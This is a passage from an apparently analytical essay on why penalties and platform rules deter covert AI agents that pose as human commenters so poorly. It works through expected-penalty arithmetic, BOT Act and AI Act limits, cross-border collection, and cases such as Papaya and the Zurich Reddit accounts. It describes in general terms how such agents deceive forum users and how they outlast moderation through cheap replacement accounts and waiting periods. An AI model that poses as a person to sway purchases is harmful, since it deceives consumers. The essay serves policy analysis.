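A breach benefits the violator on average if the gain (g) is greater than the chance of a penalty (p) times the size of that penalty (F), or g > p × F.

Suppose the maker earns $50 on each headset and one covert comment in ten leads to a sale, so each comment earns $5 on average. At California's $2,500 per violation, the maker loses money by posting a comment only if the chance of a penalty, p, is above 1 in 500. At the FTC's $53,088, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10,600. Both thresholds seem easy for a regulator to exceed.

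But a penalty requires several steps, and any of them can fail. Suppose forums notice half of all covert campaigns, somebody traces one in five of those to a company, and a regulator successfully pursues one in fifty of the companies traced. These figures are invented, though the last is not pessimistic for a law with no known cases. Together they put the odds of a penalty at 1 in 500, so at $2,500 the maker breaks even. Detecting every campaign would raise the odds to 1 in 250. If the regulator successfully pursued one traced company in ten, the odds would rise to 1 in 100 without better detection.

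The calculation so far holds only if the maker can pay the full penalty. If the 400 personas write 4,000 comments a week for 50 weeks, they produce 200,000 comments. At $5 each, the gain is $1 million, though the real gain would probably be lower, since later comments reach people who have already read earlier ones. At $2,500 per comment, the theoretical penalty is $500 million. But if the company is worth only $3 million, it can lose no more than that, so the chance of punishment has to exceed one in three before the campaign loses money.

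The company's exposure reaches $3 million, the most it can pay, after 1,200 comments, or a little over two days of posting. Further comments add to its gain but not to the penalty it can pay. A per-violation penalty therefore works best against someone who posts a few fake comments and has a lot to lose. It works less well against the offenders that cheap agents favor, who post many comments and have little to lose.

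Article 50 has a simpler problem, which is that the fine for breaching it can be too small. If the maker is a small company with a turnover of €10 million, an authority can fine it at most 3% of that, or €300,000. The campaign has earned about $1 million, so it would still make a profit even if the fine were certain, unless a consumer authority added a fine of its own or the authorities stopped the campaign early.

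Making offenders hand back their gains doesn't solve this either. A company that returns its profit only when caught still comes out ahead on average, as long as it sometimes escapes. Judge Cote ordered Papaya to give up its $719 million gain but refused to double the amount. A similar company with an even chance of escaping would keep half its gain on average, minus legal costs and any business lost in the scandal.

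Companies have often paid less in settlements than they gained from the breach, or nothing. Sunday Riley, the cosmetics company whose staff reviewed its own products, paid no money in 2019, and two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it would deter nobody. When a company has little money, the FTC can still name its owners in the order. TruHeight's two owners are bound by the same judgment and restrictions as the company, and a second breach would cost up to $53,088 per violation. Breaking the rules again is therefore riskier for them than a first breach is for strangers who start a new company.

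### Operators who are abroad or can't be found

Being based abroad doesn't protect a company that needs American customers. JDI Dating was English, Shein is based in Singapore and Papaya in Israel, and all three faced legal action in the United States. Shein had just gone public in Hong Kong and sells to millions of Americans, so paying $100 million was presumably cheaper than a long legal fight.

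A fine is harder to collect when the operator has no assets in the country that imposed it. Courts often enforce foreign judgments between companies, but they generally refuse to collect another country's fines. Suppose a marketing firm with six employees and a rented server promotes headsets to Californians from a country whose authorities have no interest in the case. California's attorney general could win in court and still be unable to collect. The attorney general would also first have to show that the people targeted were in California, because the BOT Act protects only them, and Perkins Coie noted that it is often difficult or impossible to tell where somebody online is.

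The EU has tried to solve this for other parts of the AI Act by requiring foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the Union. Providers who only have to make a chat agent identify itself don't need one. A national authority can therefore have a clear case against a provider with no office, bank account or representative in Europe.

Regulators can get around some of this by going after whoever benefits at home. If the headset maker is in Ohio, using an agency abroad doesn't protect it much, because the maker is also liable for the endorsements. But someone still has to prove that the maker hired the agency, and the contract is abroad.

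### Losses too small to complain about

The newcomer paid $180 for a headset he might have bought anyway. If an honest thread would have led him to a model that suited him better, he has lost perhaps $30. He is unlikely to spend an evening on a complaint over that, and he can't complain about a deception he hasn't noticed. At $30 each, the loss across the campaign's 20,000 sales would be $600,000, enough for a lawsuit if one person had suffered it.

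Class actions exist for losses of this kind, but lawyers need an identifiable company and a group of buyers who can show that the posts affected them. Many of those buyers never posted in the thread, and few will remember a comment they read before ordering. This is easier with review sites, where every buyer was shown the same fake star ratings. There is no purchase to refund in the case of Marta, the agent in the role-playing chat.

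### What platforms ban, and what they put up with

A forum can act the same day, without proof of intent and regardless of the account's country. Platforms changed their rules on AI content considerably in 2026. *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026) describes the changes, some of which took effect within days of each other.

| Platform | Measure |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | A button for reporting posts that look like "AI slop" |
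| Snapchat | No recommendations for fully AI-generated videos in its short-video feed |
| YouTube | Closed 16 channels with 35 million subscribers between them for mass-produced videos |
| TikTok | Labels on realistic AI images and audio, but not on AI-written scripts, captions or hashtags |
| Meta | Automatic AI labels on Facebook and Instagram ads |
| Google | A panel on how an advertisement was made |
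| Reddit | No platform-wide AI policy, with moderators setting rules for each community |

Most of this concerns pictures, video and paid advertising. The headset agent writes plain text and buys no ads, so of the seven, only LinkedIn's button and Reddit's moderators would clearly deal with an agent like it. Reddit prohibits misleading impersonation everywhere, and the Zurich accounts broke that rule for months.

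Discord comes closer to a disclosure duty. It puts an "APP" tag beside the names of registered bots and forbids people to run ordinary user accounts through software. A label next to every message is roughly what Article 50(1) requires. An agent that logs in as a person avoids the label, and Discord has to find the agent before it can enforce the ban.

Game publishers commonly ban players from using bots, and some sue the companies that sell them. In 2017 Blizzard, the publisher of *Overwatch*, won a default judgment of about $8.6 million in California against Bossland, a German company that sold bots and cheats for its games. Suing the seller makes sense because a banned player can open another account, while a company with thousands of customers has something to lose. These bans apply only to players, so a publisher that bars Dana from sending an agent to play her tournament can still fill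 the lobby with its own agents.

Platforms have reasons to police agents, since people leave a forum when they stop trusting one another and advertisers don't want to pay for an audience of software. But platforms also benefit from delay, because a busy forum looks healthier than a quiet one and closing accounts lowers the quarterly user figures. The FTC's case against Match Group, which a court later dismissed in part, suggests how much revenue can be at stake. According to the agency, people bought almost 500,000 subscriptions within a day of seeing an advertisement about a message from a fraudulent account.

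No one requires American platforms to do much about known breaches. California's legislature dropped platform duties from the BOT Act, including a 72-hour limit for dealing with users' reports (Epiq). In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to act against platforms' ad optimization, which may help impersonation scams spread (Newsroom America). Europe has gone further. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because anyone could buy the blue checkmark, which suggested that X had verified the account.

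Even a platform willing to enforce its rules mostly punishes accounts, which are cheap to replace. Suppose a new account costs $1 and writes ten posts a week for two weeks before a moderator closes it. If each post is worth $5 to the agent's maker, the first one covers the cost of the account, and all 20 are worth $100. Reddit hid most of the Zurich accounts, but the rest were enough to finish the experiment. Megaris notes in *Customer Review Fraud Top of FTC's Priority List* that Sephora's checks didn't stop Sunday Riley's staff from posting fake reviews either.

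A forum can make banned accounts harder to replace by having new members wait a month before they recommend anything. This annoys people who came to ask about headsets, and an agent can spend the month chatting about joysticks for a few cents. It would hurt the maker more if the forum banned every link to its shop, or if a retailer stopped selling the headset, because a brand is harder to replace than a $1 account. But a competitor could abuse such a penalty by running a few clumsy agents that praise the headset and letting the moderators catch them, which could get the maker banned for something it didn't do.

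### Why Skillz could win

Papaya is the clearest example of a company that a court has ordered to pay a large sum for using software that posed as people. Its case had almost everything the headset case lacks.

Papaya was worth suing because it had money, much of it from the United States. Perkins Coie reports that in 2024 the company claimed a million daily users and said that 95% of its users were American. It took their entry fees through app stores and payment companies that an American court can reach, though collecting from Papaya has still been difficult.

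The company also had one direct competitor, Skillz, which was losing customers to it. Skillz knew the business well enough to suspect that nobody could fill twenty-player tournaments so quickly, and it stood to receive the money if it won. Lawyers at a regulator like the FTC don't know the cash-tournament business as well, and their salaries don't depend on winning a case.

Above all, Skillz could obtain Papaya's records. American civil procedure lets each side demand documents from the other, so Skillz didn't have to identify bots by how they played. According to the complaint, Papaya's promotion rules prohibited players from entering by "robotic" means. Perkins Coie now advises game companies to preserve documents about their use of bots, since a plaintiff or regulator will ask for them first. This is sound advice for a company that has told the truth, because its records should support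 its account.

A rival of the headset maker would find the same lawsuit much less attractive. If five competitors shared the $1 million in lost profit equally, each lost $200,000, while Skillz's award for legal fees alone was about $10.1 million. A simpler case might cost a tenth of that, about $1 million, and still lose money. The rival would also have to hand over its own marketing records, which could expose any agents it runs itself. If it runs none, it could copy the maker's whole campaign for about $80 a week instead of suing.
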